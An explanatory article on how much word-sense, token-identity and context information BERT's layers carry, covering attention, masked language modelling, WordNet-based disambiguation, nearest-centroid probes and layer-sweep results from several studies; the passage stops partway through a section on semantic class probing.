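# Word-sense information across the layers of BERT, and why the most useful layer is not always the last

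## BERT's layers, word senses and how the two are compared

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google published in 2018. It takes in a stretch of text and represents each word by a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, adding information from the rest of the sentence to each word's vector. The word "mouse" therefore ends up with one vector in a sentence about cheese and a different one in a sentence about computers. These vectors are useful for working out which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended, but how useful depends on the layer they come from. In measurements since 2019, an earlier layer has often worked better than the last, even though the last has all the model's processing behind it.

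BERT is old for its field, but the textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still calls it the most widely used model of its kind. The original weights have not changed since their release, so older measurements of the model still apply.

### One word on its way through the network

BERT first cuts a sentence such as "The mouse ran under the sofa" into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who introduced the model in *BERT*, show "flightless" split into "flight" and "less", with a sign on the second piece marking it as a continuation. BERT also puts a special marker before the text and another after it.

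Each piece then gets an input embedding, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the text, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. This embedding is layer 0, and it contains no information about neighbouring words. "Mouse" therefore has the same layer-0 vector whether it means the animal or the computer device, except for differences due to position and segment.

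Context enters through attention, the central operation of the Transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation and that BERT took over almost unchanged. From the current vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query for "mouse" with the key of every position, its own included, gives a set of scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for "mouse" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions at once:

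Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing the scores by the square root of d keeps them from growing too large. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel with different learned weights, and joins their results. In BERT, the words on both sides of a given word contribute to its result.

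A feed-forward step follows, which applies the same small network to each position separately, so no information passes between words in this step. Both steps have a residual connection, which means the layer adds the step's input back to its output and then rescales the sum. Vaswani and colleagues write this as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). Each layer therefore modifies the vector it receives rather than replacing it. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), a study of attention in translation models, points out that each position keeps a significant share of its original word-piece embedding for this reason. Translation encoders typically have six layers, though, so one has to measure how much of the embedding survives BERT's twelve or twenty-four.

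BERT-base has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, while BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors. Counting layer 0, each word piece has 13 vectors in BERT-base and 25 in BERT-large. A word's contextual vector is the vector the model produces for one occurrence of that word at one layer. When a word is split into several pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' vectors.

BERT learns all its weights in training, mostly on a task called masked language modelling (MLM). Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the word pieces in each text at random and trained the model to predict them from the surrounding words. They replaced 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask symbol and 10% with a random piece, and left the other 10% unchanged. In their example, "my dog is hairy", the last word becomes the mask symbol, becomes "apple", or stays the same. Because the input doesn't show which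 unmasked words are random replacements or which ones the model will have to predict, the model must maintain a usable contextual vector at every position. The predictions come from the last layer alone, and the lower layers learn only through their effect on it. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another in the source text.

### Word senses and the task of choosing between them

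A word sense is one of the meanings a dictionary or database lists for a word. In *Word Senses and WordNet*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the examples of "mouse", which can mean a small rodent or a device for moving a cursor, and "bank", which can mean a financial institution or a sloping mound. Linguists call it homonymy when the meanings have no connection that a speaker would notice, as with "bank", and polysemy when one meaning developed from another, as with "mouse", where the device was named after the animal it resembles.

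Most research on English uses the senses in WordNet, a database that experts at Princeton compiled. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into synsets, each with a short definition. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets and 206,941 word-sense pairs, according to WordNet's *wnstats*. Only 26,896 of its 155,287 words, about 17%, have more than one sense, but these are the words people use most. Penn reports in the university lecture *Word sense disambiguation* that 84% of the word occurrences in the British National Corpus are of words with several WordNet senses.

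Many of the distinctions are very fine. "Star" has eight senses as a noun, and Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, note that two of them are celestial bodies that differ only in whether the star is visible from Earth at night. Verbs are divided even more finely, and "run" has 41 senses, twelve of them kinds of motion. People also disagree about such cases. The same paper cites estimates of human performance of about 80% on WordNet's senses and 90% on coarser groupings, so a program that scores in the seventies is closer to the practical limit than it may seem.

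Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing which of a word's listed senses is intended in a sentence. Systems that learn from examples mostly use SemCor, a collection of 352 documents in which annotators marked about 226,000 words with their WordNet senses. SemCor is the largest hand-labelled corpus of its kind, but *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) reports that it covers only 16.1% of WordNet's senses, so systems trained on it have no labelled examples of the rest.

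The standard test set comes from *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017), which put five older datasets into one format. It has 7,253 words to disambiguate, with an average of 5.8 candidate senses each. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the system's answers that are right) and recall (R, the share of all test words it gets right) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A system that answers for 80 of 100 test words and gets 60 right has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. If a system answers for every word, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share it gets right.

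Any such score needs a baseline, because some senses are far more common than others. Always choosing each word's most frequent sense in SemCor, without looking at the sentence, gives 64.8. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues obtained 72.2 with BERT-base and 73.5 with BERT-large, using the sum of the last four layers. BERT therefore improves on the baseline by between seven and nine points, and a difference of one or two points between layers is a fair part of that gain.

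### Comparing vectors by their direction

Those results come from a very simple procedure. It rests on cosine similarity, which measures how far two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

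A sense centroid is the average of the contextual vectors that BERT produces for words carrying that sense in labelled sentences. A new occurrence of a word gets the sense whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity with the occurrence's vector. The papers call this nearest-centroid classifier 1NN, for "one nearest neighbour".

Suppose a layer had only two dimensions and SemCor had two sentences for each meaning of "mouse". The vectors for the animal sense are (5, 1) and (3, 1), so their centroid is (4, 1). The vectors for the device sense are (1, 3) and (1, 5), so their centroid is (1, 4). In a new sentence, "mouse" has the vector (3, 2), which has length √13. Both centroids have length √17.

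- Animal: (3 × 4 + 2 × 1) / (√13 × √17) = 14 / 14.87 = 0.94
- Device: (3 × 1 + 2 × 4) / (√13 × √17) = 11 / 14.87 = 0.74

The classifier picks the animal. If we add a centroid for the rodent sense of "rat" at (2, 1), its cosine with the new vector is 0.99, higher than that of either "mouse" centroid. This doesn't affect disambiguation, because "rat" is not among the candidates for "mouse". But in sense matching, the program searches all senses of all words, so it would wrongly choose "rat". Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados stress that a vector must still carry information about which word it stands for in matching, but not in disambiguation.

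This method is useful for studying BERT because it trains nothing. The model stays frozen and the only computation is an average, so a good score must come from how the vectors are already arranged. A simple test of this kind on frozen vectors is called a probe, and running it separately on each layer, with new centroids each time, is called a layer sweep. Two things make the results harder to interpret. Vectors in a layer may all point in similar directions (anisotropy), which raises every cosine, even between unrelated words. And on the standard test, words missing from SemCor are given a default sense, so part of the score doesn't depend on BERT. The main layer sweep for WSD avoids this by using a restricted version of another corpus, MASC.

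### What researchers expected of lower and upper layers

An influential account of what the layers do came before that sweep. Older language software worked in fixed stages. It labelled the parts of speech, parsed the sentence, worked out who did what to whom, and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found the same order across BERT's layers.

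"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" uses small classifiers, trained on eight labelling tasks, to find which layers hold the information each task needs. It measures this in two ways. In the first, the classifier receives a weighted mix of all layers and learns the weights. If layer ℓ has weight s(ℓ), and the weights sum to 1, the average Σ ℓ · s(ℓ) shows how high in the model the useful information lies. In the second, the classifier receives layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on upwards, and the measure is how much each added layer improves the score. By both measures, parts of speech come lowest, followed by constituents, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order is the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, at similar relative depths.

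One of their examples comes close to a question of word sense. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers on the lower layers of BERT-base label "toronto" as a place. In the higher layers, once "toronto" has been identified as the thing "smoked", the label changes to an organisation (the sports team).

For word senses, however, the evidence is indirect, because none of the eight tasks involves identifying the sense of a word. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, but information for the more semantic tasks was spread over nearly the whole network, which hardly suggests that meaning is concentrated in the last layers. The cumulative measure may also fail to show that a later layer has lost information, because a classifier given layer 10, for example, is also given layers 0 to 9.

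Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, tested each layer of BERT-base by itself, which removes that problem. They used ten tasks about whole sentences, and read the answers from the vector of the marker at the start of the text. Their summary has surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The scores are less tidy:

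| Task | Group | Best layer | Best score | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top-level constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Altered word order | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
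| Number of the object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Surface features peak in the early layers, but only one of the five "semantic" tasks peaks in the last layer. The other four peak between layers 6 and 9, the same range as the syntactic tasks. Tense and grammatical number are also very different from word sense, for example whether "mouse" means a rodent or a pointing device.

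If meaning builds up with depth, a layer sweep for word sense should give a monotonic curve, in which no layer scores below the one before it: s(0) ≤ s(1) ≤ … ≤ s(12). The last layer would then be the best or tied for best.

The shape of the curve depends on token identity and context-specificity as well as sense. Token identity is the information in a vector about which word or word piece stood at that position in the input. In the simple picture, it should fade steadily from layer 0 upwards. Context-specificity is how much a word's vector differs between sentences, and it should grow just as steadily. Sense information needs some of both. The vectors for "mouse" have to differ between sentences about animals and sentences about computers, but stay similar across different sentences about the animal. A layer cannot separate the senses if its vectors for the word are all alike, and it may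 scatter the occurrences of a single sense if the vectors change with every detail of the sentence.

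## How much each layer still records which word it is reading

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same network on three tasks and estimated how much each layer's vectors still revealed about the word at their position. When the task was MLM, the estimate fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. Researchers have since used this rise to explain weaker sense scores in BERT's last layer, but the experiment did not use BERT, and tests on BERT have not shown the same rise.

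### One network trained on three tasks

Voita and colleagues trained three copies of a Transformer with six layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512-dimensional vectors. They trained one to translate English into German, another to predict each next word from the words before it, and the third on MLM with BERT's mix of masks and random replacements. All three had the same architecture, starting weights and sentences, so differences between them had to come from the task. The main runs used 5.8 million sentence pairs from a translation competition, and the two language models were trained on only the English side. The patterns also held with English–French data, with between 2.5 and 38 million pairs, and with other starting weights.

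The idea for the comparison came from information-bottleneck theory, which describes training as a trade-off between keeping the input details that help predict the output and dropping the rest. In a Transformer, other positions also use a word's vector through attention. The details worth keeping depend on the task. In "The mouse ran under the sofa", the left-to-right model uses the top-layer vector of "mouse" to predict "ran", while the MLM model uses it to predict "mouse".

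### Mutual information between a word and its vector

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the word at a position, X, and the group of similar vectors to which its contextual vector belongs, Z:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the entropy of the word, the uncertainty in bits before seeing the vector. H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the group.

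Suppose a language had four equally common words, "mouse", "rat", "sofa" and "ran", so that H(X) is 2 bits. If every group contains only one word, the group identifies the word and the mutual information is 2 bits. If half the groups mix "mouse" and "rat" evenly and the others mix "sofa" and "ran" evenly, one bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every group mixes all four evenly, it is 0. Splitting a word over several groups does not lower the mutual information. "Mouse" could have one group for the animal and another for the device, and either group would still identify the word.

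Contextual vectors are almost never identical, so they have to be grouped before they can be counted. Voita and colleagues collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent word pieces at each layer. They sorted these into 10,000 clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each vector to the nearest of a set of centres and then moves the centres to fit. Counting how often each word piece falls into each cluster gives the probabilities in the formula. The highest possible value would be about 10 bits if all 1,000 word pieces were equally common, but it is lower because their frequencies differ.

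### The fall and the recovery

The first measurement used ordinary text, with no masks or replacements:

| Training task | What the network predicts | Token identity from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The German sentence, through a second network that reads the top layer | Falls, but much less sharply than in left-to-right prediction |
| Left-to-right prediction | The next word, from the current word's top vector | Falls |
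| MLM | The original word at a position, from that position's top vector | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |

The first two results were roughly what Voita and colleagues expected. A translation system must retain exactly which word it is translating, while a model that predicts the next word can discard some details of the current one. The MLM curve surprised them. They called its fall "context encoding" and its later recovery "token reconstruction".

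They then repeated the comparison without clusters. They drew 100 words from the 5,000 most frequent, took 1,000 occurrences of each, and mixed in 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar input embeddings. For "is", these include "are", "was" and "were". For each occurrence of the chosen word, they checked how many of the nearest vectors belonged to the same word. The curves closely matched those from the first comparison.

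The same nearest-neighbour method can track other properties. In the MLM network, the identity of the adjacent words became more important up to layer 2 and less important after that. The word's grammatical category also became less important in the higher layers. Both results are consistent with a network that first takes in context and then predicts the word.

Voita and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the vectors by comparing adjacent layers with canonical correlation analysis. This method finds linear combinations of the entries in one set of vectors that correlate with combinations in the other. Its similarity score is 1 if the two sets are linear transformations of each other, and 0 if nothing correlates. In the translation network, each layer changed the vectors less than the layer below it. The left-to-right and MLM networks showed no such steady decline. In the MLM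 network, recovering the identity of rare words in the upper layers seemed to take larger changes than it did for frequent words.

In another experiment, Voita and colleagues blocked attention to one word at a single layer and measured how much the other words' vectors changed. Rare words generally had the most influence, but not in the lower layers of the MLM network. The researchers suspected that training with masks and random replacements teaches a network not to rely on a word before processing its context. When they randomly replaced 10% of the input words while training the other two networks, the extreme influence of rare words disappeared in those networks too.

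### Information about the input or about the answer

On ordinary text, the word that the MLM network has to predict is the same as the input word. The recovery in the top layers could therefore reflect information about the input word, or a prediction that happens to match it. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues prepared text as in training and kept only the positions where a random word had replaced the original. In "The apple ran under the sofa", for example, "apple" might have replaced "mouse", the word the network should predict.

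At these positions, deeper layers held less information about the input word and more about the original word. The left-to-right network showed the same pattern, with information about the current word falling and information about the next word, which it had to predict, rising. "Token reconstruction" therefore looks more like the network's prediction than recovered information about the input. On ordinary text, the predicted word is usually the same as the input word.

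BERT's training gives a reason for both phases. Among the positions the network has to predict, random replacements and unchanged words are equally common, so a real word at one of these positions is correct only about half the time. Copying the input word would therefore often give the wrong answer, but the word is still useful evidence for the prediction.

A recovery of this kind is impossible for a whole layer. The vectors of layer ℓ + 1 are computed from those of layer ℓ and nothing else, so the full set T(ℓ + 1) cannot contain more information about the input than T(ℓ):

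I(X; T(ℓ + 1)) ≤ I(X; T(ℓ))

A single position's new vector depends on the vectors at every position in the layer below, so it can gain information about its word from the other positions. Attention may already have copied information about "mouse" into the vector for "ran". Even without such a copy, the rest of the sentence makes some words more likely than others. If the word was randomly replaced, only this context can help recover the original, because the original word never entered the network.

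Some evidence suggests that BERT copies information about words into the vectors of their neighbours. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to recover neighbouring input words from a single contextual vector of the released BERT-base. They sometimes recovered words up to three positions away, but far less often than the word at the vector's own position. Recovery became less frequent with distance and in deeper layers. Their targets included position embeddings, so some of this success may come from information about the position rather than the word.

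### What the clusters measure

A lower estimate does not prove that a layer has erased information. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) examined networks without randomness and with strictly increasing activation functions. If the inputs come from a finite set, almost any choice of weights gives each input a distinct vector, so the true mutual information is constant. Earlier researchers' estimates changed only because they had divided the activations into intervals, or bins. Those estimates tracked how tightly the vectors clustered.

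*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) extends the point to left-to-right Transformers. Two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position, and an algorithm can recover the exact prompt from a layer's vectors by testing candidate words one at a time. If this holds for the left-to-right network of Voita and colleagues, its top vectors still determine the input word, even though the estimate falls. The argument does not directly apply to BERT, where each vector also depends on later words.

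The results also depend on how one groups the vectors. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, confirmed that different binning methods can produce qualitatively different curves. They also studied networks whose values were discrete from the start, which allowed an exact calculation. Information still fell in the output layer during training in all their experiments. They and Goldfeld and colleagues follow layers during training, whereas Voita and colleagues compare layers after training, but the choice of groups affects both kinds of study.

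The MLM curve is therefore best read as a measure of how well vectors group by word. The nearest-neighbour check supports the evidence for that grouping, but it also depends on which vectors are close together, so it can't show whether information about the word is lost when vectors no longer group by it.

The experiment also gives little evidence about where a recovery would begin in BERT. Two layers are a third of the six-layer network, but BERT-base has twelve layers and a second training task, on pairs of passages. The main estimate covers only very frequent word pieces, although rare words seemed to need the larger changes near the top.

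### Recovering the input word from released BERT

Brunner and colleagues ran 408 examples (21,723 word pieces) through BERT-base with its original weights and tried to match each contextual vector with the input embedding it came from. They chose among the input embeddings from the same example, 58 on average, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

One method used no training and picked the candidate input embedding closest to the contextual vector. This worked well up to layer 4, after which the success rate fell roughly linearly. A second method trained a linear map for each layer to turn its vectors back into input embeddings. On new sentences, the map for layer 12 still recovered 93% of the word pieces by cosine similarity. Most of the information about token identity was therefore still present at layer 12, but in a different form from the input.

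This task is easier than naming a word from the whole vocabulary, and the position embedding could again help. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains much of the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, and recovery stays high well beyond that layer.

Maps trained on one layer did not work equally well on others. The map trained on layer 1 fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12, while the map trained on layer 12 worked better the earlier the layer. A map trained on layer 11 did noticeably worse on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suggest that BERT's second training task altered the last layer.

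*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) reports a similar result without using a new map. The part of BERT that predicts words from the last layer's vectors can also nearly reconstruct the input from an earlier layer's vectors, although it was trained only on the last layer's.

A word can be recoverable from a vector even when another input influences that vector more. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each input embedding would alter a given vector. They divided the size of the gradient for each input by the total over all inputs. The median share of the word's own input was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. Even the last figure is well above the 1.7% that an equal split among 58 word pieces would give. But in the last two layers, another input had more effect than the word's own at 30% of positions.

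A stricter measure gives an even smaller figure. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) splits each BERT-base vector e into a sum of four parts: the input embedding i carried up by the residual connections, the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward steps, and fixed offsets. The input's share is defined as (e · i) / ‖e‖², so that the four shares add up to 1. It starts as the largest share and falls to 0.045 in layer 12. This measure counts only what remains of the original embedding. A linear map can still identify the word because the attention and feed-forward parts can also depend on it.

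None of these BERT tests shows the recovery that Voita and colleagues found. Brunner and colleagues identify fewer input words from their vectors at deeper layers. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) clusters BERT's vectors and also finds fewer clusters that reflect shared strings of letters from layer to layer. But these tests don't rule a recovery out. A trained map can compensate for vectors that have moved, so it may hide a change in how they group. The untrained lookup measures whether a vector still resembles its input embedding, so it could miss the occurrences of "mouse" drawing together in the last layer if they did so far from that embedding.

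### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, repeated the untrained lookup with BERT's whole vocabulary as candidates. For their example, the word "ashamed" in a film review, the correct input embedding is the nearest up to layer 9, the second nearest at layer 10, and outside the five nearest at layers 11 and 12. This is weak evidence about the original model, because it covers one word in a BERT that had received further training to classify film reviews, a task that needs only the last layer's vector for the opening marker.

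A closer comparison is RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but trains on MLM alone. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained linear decoders to name the input words from RoBERTa-large's vectors. They also showed how such a test limits the mutual information from below. If a decoder is right with probability P and the V words of the vocabulary are equally common, then approximately:

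I ≥ P log₂(V − 1) − H(P)

H(P) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P. With 30,000 words and a success rate of 93%, the vector must contain at least 13.5 of the possible 14.9 bits. A poor decoder lowers this minimum, but that doesn't prove the information is absent. In RoBERTa-large, recovery declined gradually from the first layer to the last. This is evidence against the idea that MLM training generally makes token identity easier to read in the top layers, though here too a trained decoder might miss a change in grouping.

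Speech models offer better support for the link with the training task. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) found that in wav2vec 2.0, which learns to identify masked stretches of sound, the vectors first become less similar to the input features from layer to layer and then more similar, except in the last two layers. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) found that this return is clearest in models trained to recover those input features and weaker in models trained to recover an intermediate layer. In an untrained network the vectors hardly change from layer to layer, so the architecture alone does not produce the pattern.

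In text models, the training task alone does not determine how well each layer records the input word. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which predict text from left to right, and on embedding models. The probes identified tokens best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Voita and colleagues found no such recovery in their small left-to-right network. In OPT, another left-to-right model, Wang and colleagues found that the input words were easiest to recover from the middle layers. These studies used different models and different probes, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

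## How much a word's vector changes with its sentence

A word's vector can differ a great deal from one sentence to the next and still identify the word. By the best-known measure, this variation grows with depth in BERT and is greatest near the top. The words whose vectors vary most include "the" and "of", however, so this variation is weak evidence that the upper layers hold the most information about meaning. Classifiers trained to recognize broad classes of meaning gain most from the lower layers and hardly anything from the last two.

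### Three measures of context-specificity

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared BERT-base with two other language models, ELMo and GPT-2. ELMo has an input layer that builds each word's vector from its letters, followed by two recurrent layers that read the text word by word in both directions. The GPT-2 model was a 12-layer Transformer that reads from left to right. The sentences came from a series of competitions on sentence similarity, where the same words appear in many contexts. For example, "dog" occurs in one sentence about a panda dog running along a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts.

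Suppose a word w occurs in n sentences and has the vectors v₁, …, vₙ at some layer. Its self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of different occurrences:

SelfSim(w) = Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ) / (n² − n)

A value of 1 means the word's vector points in the same direction in every sentence. Lower values mean the vectors are more context-specific.

Intra-sentence similarity compares the different words of one sentence. If a sentence s has m words with vectors u₁, …, uₘ, and ū is their average, then:

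IntraSim(s) = (1/m) Σᵢ cos(ū, uᵢ)

A word's self-similarity might be low because the model moves the vectors of all the words in a sentence towards one point, or because it changes each word's vector separately and keeps them distinct.

Maximum explainable variance starts from a matrix that holds all the vectors of one word. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the size of the matrix along its main directions, and the measure is the share of the largest:

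MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh presents this share as an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace all of the word's contextual vectors. The replacement would be perfect if the share were 1.

### Anisotropy and how to correct for it

A word's self-similarity should be judged against the average cosine between random words in the same layer. That average would be 0 in an isotropic layer, where vectors point evenly in all directions, but it is higher in an anisotropic layer, where all the vectors lie within a narrow cone. If the average is 0.99, the occurrences of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 are less alike than unrelated words are.

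Ethayarajh therefore draws random word occurrences, takes their average cosine at each layer as a baseline, and subtracts it:

SelfSim*(w) = SelfSim(w) − baseline

Intra-sentence similarity has the same baseline. The baseline for maximum explainable variance is the share of variance that the first principal component explains in the vectors of randomly chosen words.

The correction can reverse a result, as these invented figures for "mouse" show:

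| Layer | Self-similarity | Random words | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Upper | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The raw figures suggest that the occurrences of "mouse" are more alike in the upper layer. After correction they are less alike.

Subtracting the baseline also lowers the highest possible self-similarity from 1, the maximum for a cosine, to 1 minus the baseline. That limit is 0.70 for the lower layer and 0.25 for the upper one. In an extremely anisotropic layer, where the baseline is close to 1, no word can have a corrected self-similarity far above zero.

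Another method is to subtract the average vector before taking cosines. Suppose two occurrences of "mouse" have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the average over all words is (10, 0). The raw cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) centres the vectors this way before every similarity measurement, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen 3.

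### Results for BERT, ELMo and GPT-2

Only corrected self-similarity behaves regularly in all three models that Ethayarajh tested:

| Measure | BERT-base | ELMo | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity, corrected | Falls towards the top | Falls towards the top | Falls, to almost 0 in the last layer |
| Average cosine of random words | Rises overall, but is much higher at layer 11 than at layer 12 | Rises overall, from about 0 in the input layer | About 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbs steeply to almost 1 |
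| Intra-sentence similarity, corrected | Falls overall, with exceptions such as layer 12 | Rises | Close to 0 in most layers |

In GPT-2's last layer, the baseline is near 1, so the corrected value had to be close to zero. That value is therefore weak evidence of how much context affects the vectors, though Ethayarajh describes the layer as almost maximally context-specific.

The intra-sentence results show that the models produce context-specific vectors in different ways. In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence become more similar as they incorporate their shared context. In BERT, they mostly become less similar, although they remain more similar than the vectors of random words at every layer.

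After correction, maximum explainable variance averaged below 5% in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concluded that the models do not simply give each word one of a few fixed sense vectors. However, the figure doesn't fit the paper's formula, which yields 1, or 100%, for ELMo's input layer because a word has the same vector there in every sentence. The paper reports an average below 5% for all of ELMo's layers, even before correction. Ethayarajh probably subtracted each word's average vector first, as is usual in principal component analysis, in which case the figure measures how much of the variation around that average lies along a single line. A low value is still evidence against exactly one vector per sense, because if a word had two such vectors, all the variation would lie on the line between them. The word's occurrences could still form loose clusters, one for each sense.

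Ethayarajh also used the first principal component of each word's vectors as a fixed vector for that word, and compared these fixed vectors with human ratings of word similarity. On SimLex-999, a standard list of such ratings, the correlation was 0.315 for BERT's layer 1 and 0.320 for layer 2, but 0.221 for layer 11 and 0.233 for layer 12. GloVe, an older method that learns one vector per word, reached 0.194. The lower layers are therefore a better source of a single general-purpose vector, as one would expect if the upper layers vary more with the sentence.

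### Variation without a change of meaning

Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had among the lowest self-similarities at every layer. Ethayarajh took this to mean that the variety of a word's contexts, rather than the number of its meanings, drives the variation in its vectors. Multiple meanings can hardly explain the variation in "the" or "and", which were also among ELMo's five most variable words, though they might explain it in "of" and "to", which have several uses.

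Self-similarity cannot separate the two causes because it averages over two kinds of pairs. Let S be the average cosine between occurrences with the same sense, D the average between occurrences with different senses, and p the share of same-sense pairs. Then:

SelfSim = pS + (1 − p)D

A layer distinguishes the senses only if S is clearly larger than D. Suppose "mouse" occurs in ten sentences, five about the animal and five about the device. Of the 45 pairs, 20 share a sense and 25 do not. Two layers could then give these results:

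- S = 0.70 and D = 0.50: (20 × 0.70 + 25 × 0.50) / 45 = 0.59
- S = 0.60 and D = 0.58: (20 × 0.60 + 25 × 0.58) / 45 = 0.59

Both layers have the same self-similarity, but the second hardly separates the animal from the device.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, came closer to measuring the difference between S and D by controlling which senses went into the average. From SemCor they took 418 English words with one WordNet sense and 418 with several. Each word with one sense had ten sentences, and each word with several had three sets of ten: one using a single sense, one sampled at random, and one covering the word's senses as evenly as possible. The balanced set for "room", for example, includes the senses of chamber, space and opportunity. On average, a word's most common sense made up 71% of its random set and 47% of its balanced set.

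In every layer of BERT-base, words with only one sense had the highest self-similarity, followed by the single-sense sets, the random sets and the balanced sets. The single-sense and balanced sets contain the same words, so subtracting one set's self-similarity from the other's cancels any baseline for the layer. The difference, roughly (1 − p)(S − D), was positive in every layer, so a word's vectors are further apart, on average, between different senses than within one sense.

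The vectors of words with several senses vary more than those of words with one, even when all ten sentences use the same sense, and the reason is less obvious. Garí Soler and Apidianaki attribute this to the more varied contexts in which such words appear in BERT's training data. If they are right, self-similarity partly reflects a word's contexts in training, whatever the test sentences are about.

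Frequency could be another reason, since common words tend to have more senses. To check this, they sorted the words with several senses into groups with two or three, four to six, and more than six senses, and balanced all the groups for frequency. In a separate comparison, they balanced the groups for part of speech. The differences shrank, but words with more senses still had lower self-similarity. The differences remained significant in most layers of English BERT, while in ELMo those between words with few and many senses were no longer significant.

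These are averages over many words and predict less about a single word. Classifiers that used BERT's cosines to decide whether a word had one sense or several were right for 76% to 79% of the test words. A classifier that used only the word's frequency reached 77%, a difference of at most two or three of the 126 test words. BERT had a clearer lead in sorting words into four groups by number of senses, with 49% against 41%.

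Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tested how cleanly the occurrences of a word fall into groups. They clustered ten occurrences of each of 56 words by cosine, without sense labels, and compared cluster quality with how well people agreed when rating the similarity of the same occurrences. The correlation rose to 0.69 at layer 10, then fell slightly. The correlation between cluster quality and how often people gave middling ratings was less regular across layers, with peaks at layers 3 and 8.

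### Broad classes of meaning

A classifier can pick out the variation that relates to meaning. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) used Wikipedia text labelled with 34 semantic classes. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". For each class and each layer of BERT-base, they trained a small neural network to decide from a word's contextual vector whether the word belonged to the class. They then tested the classifiers on other words, and counted a word in a given class as correct if the classifier was right on at least half of the word's sentences.

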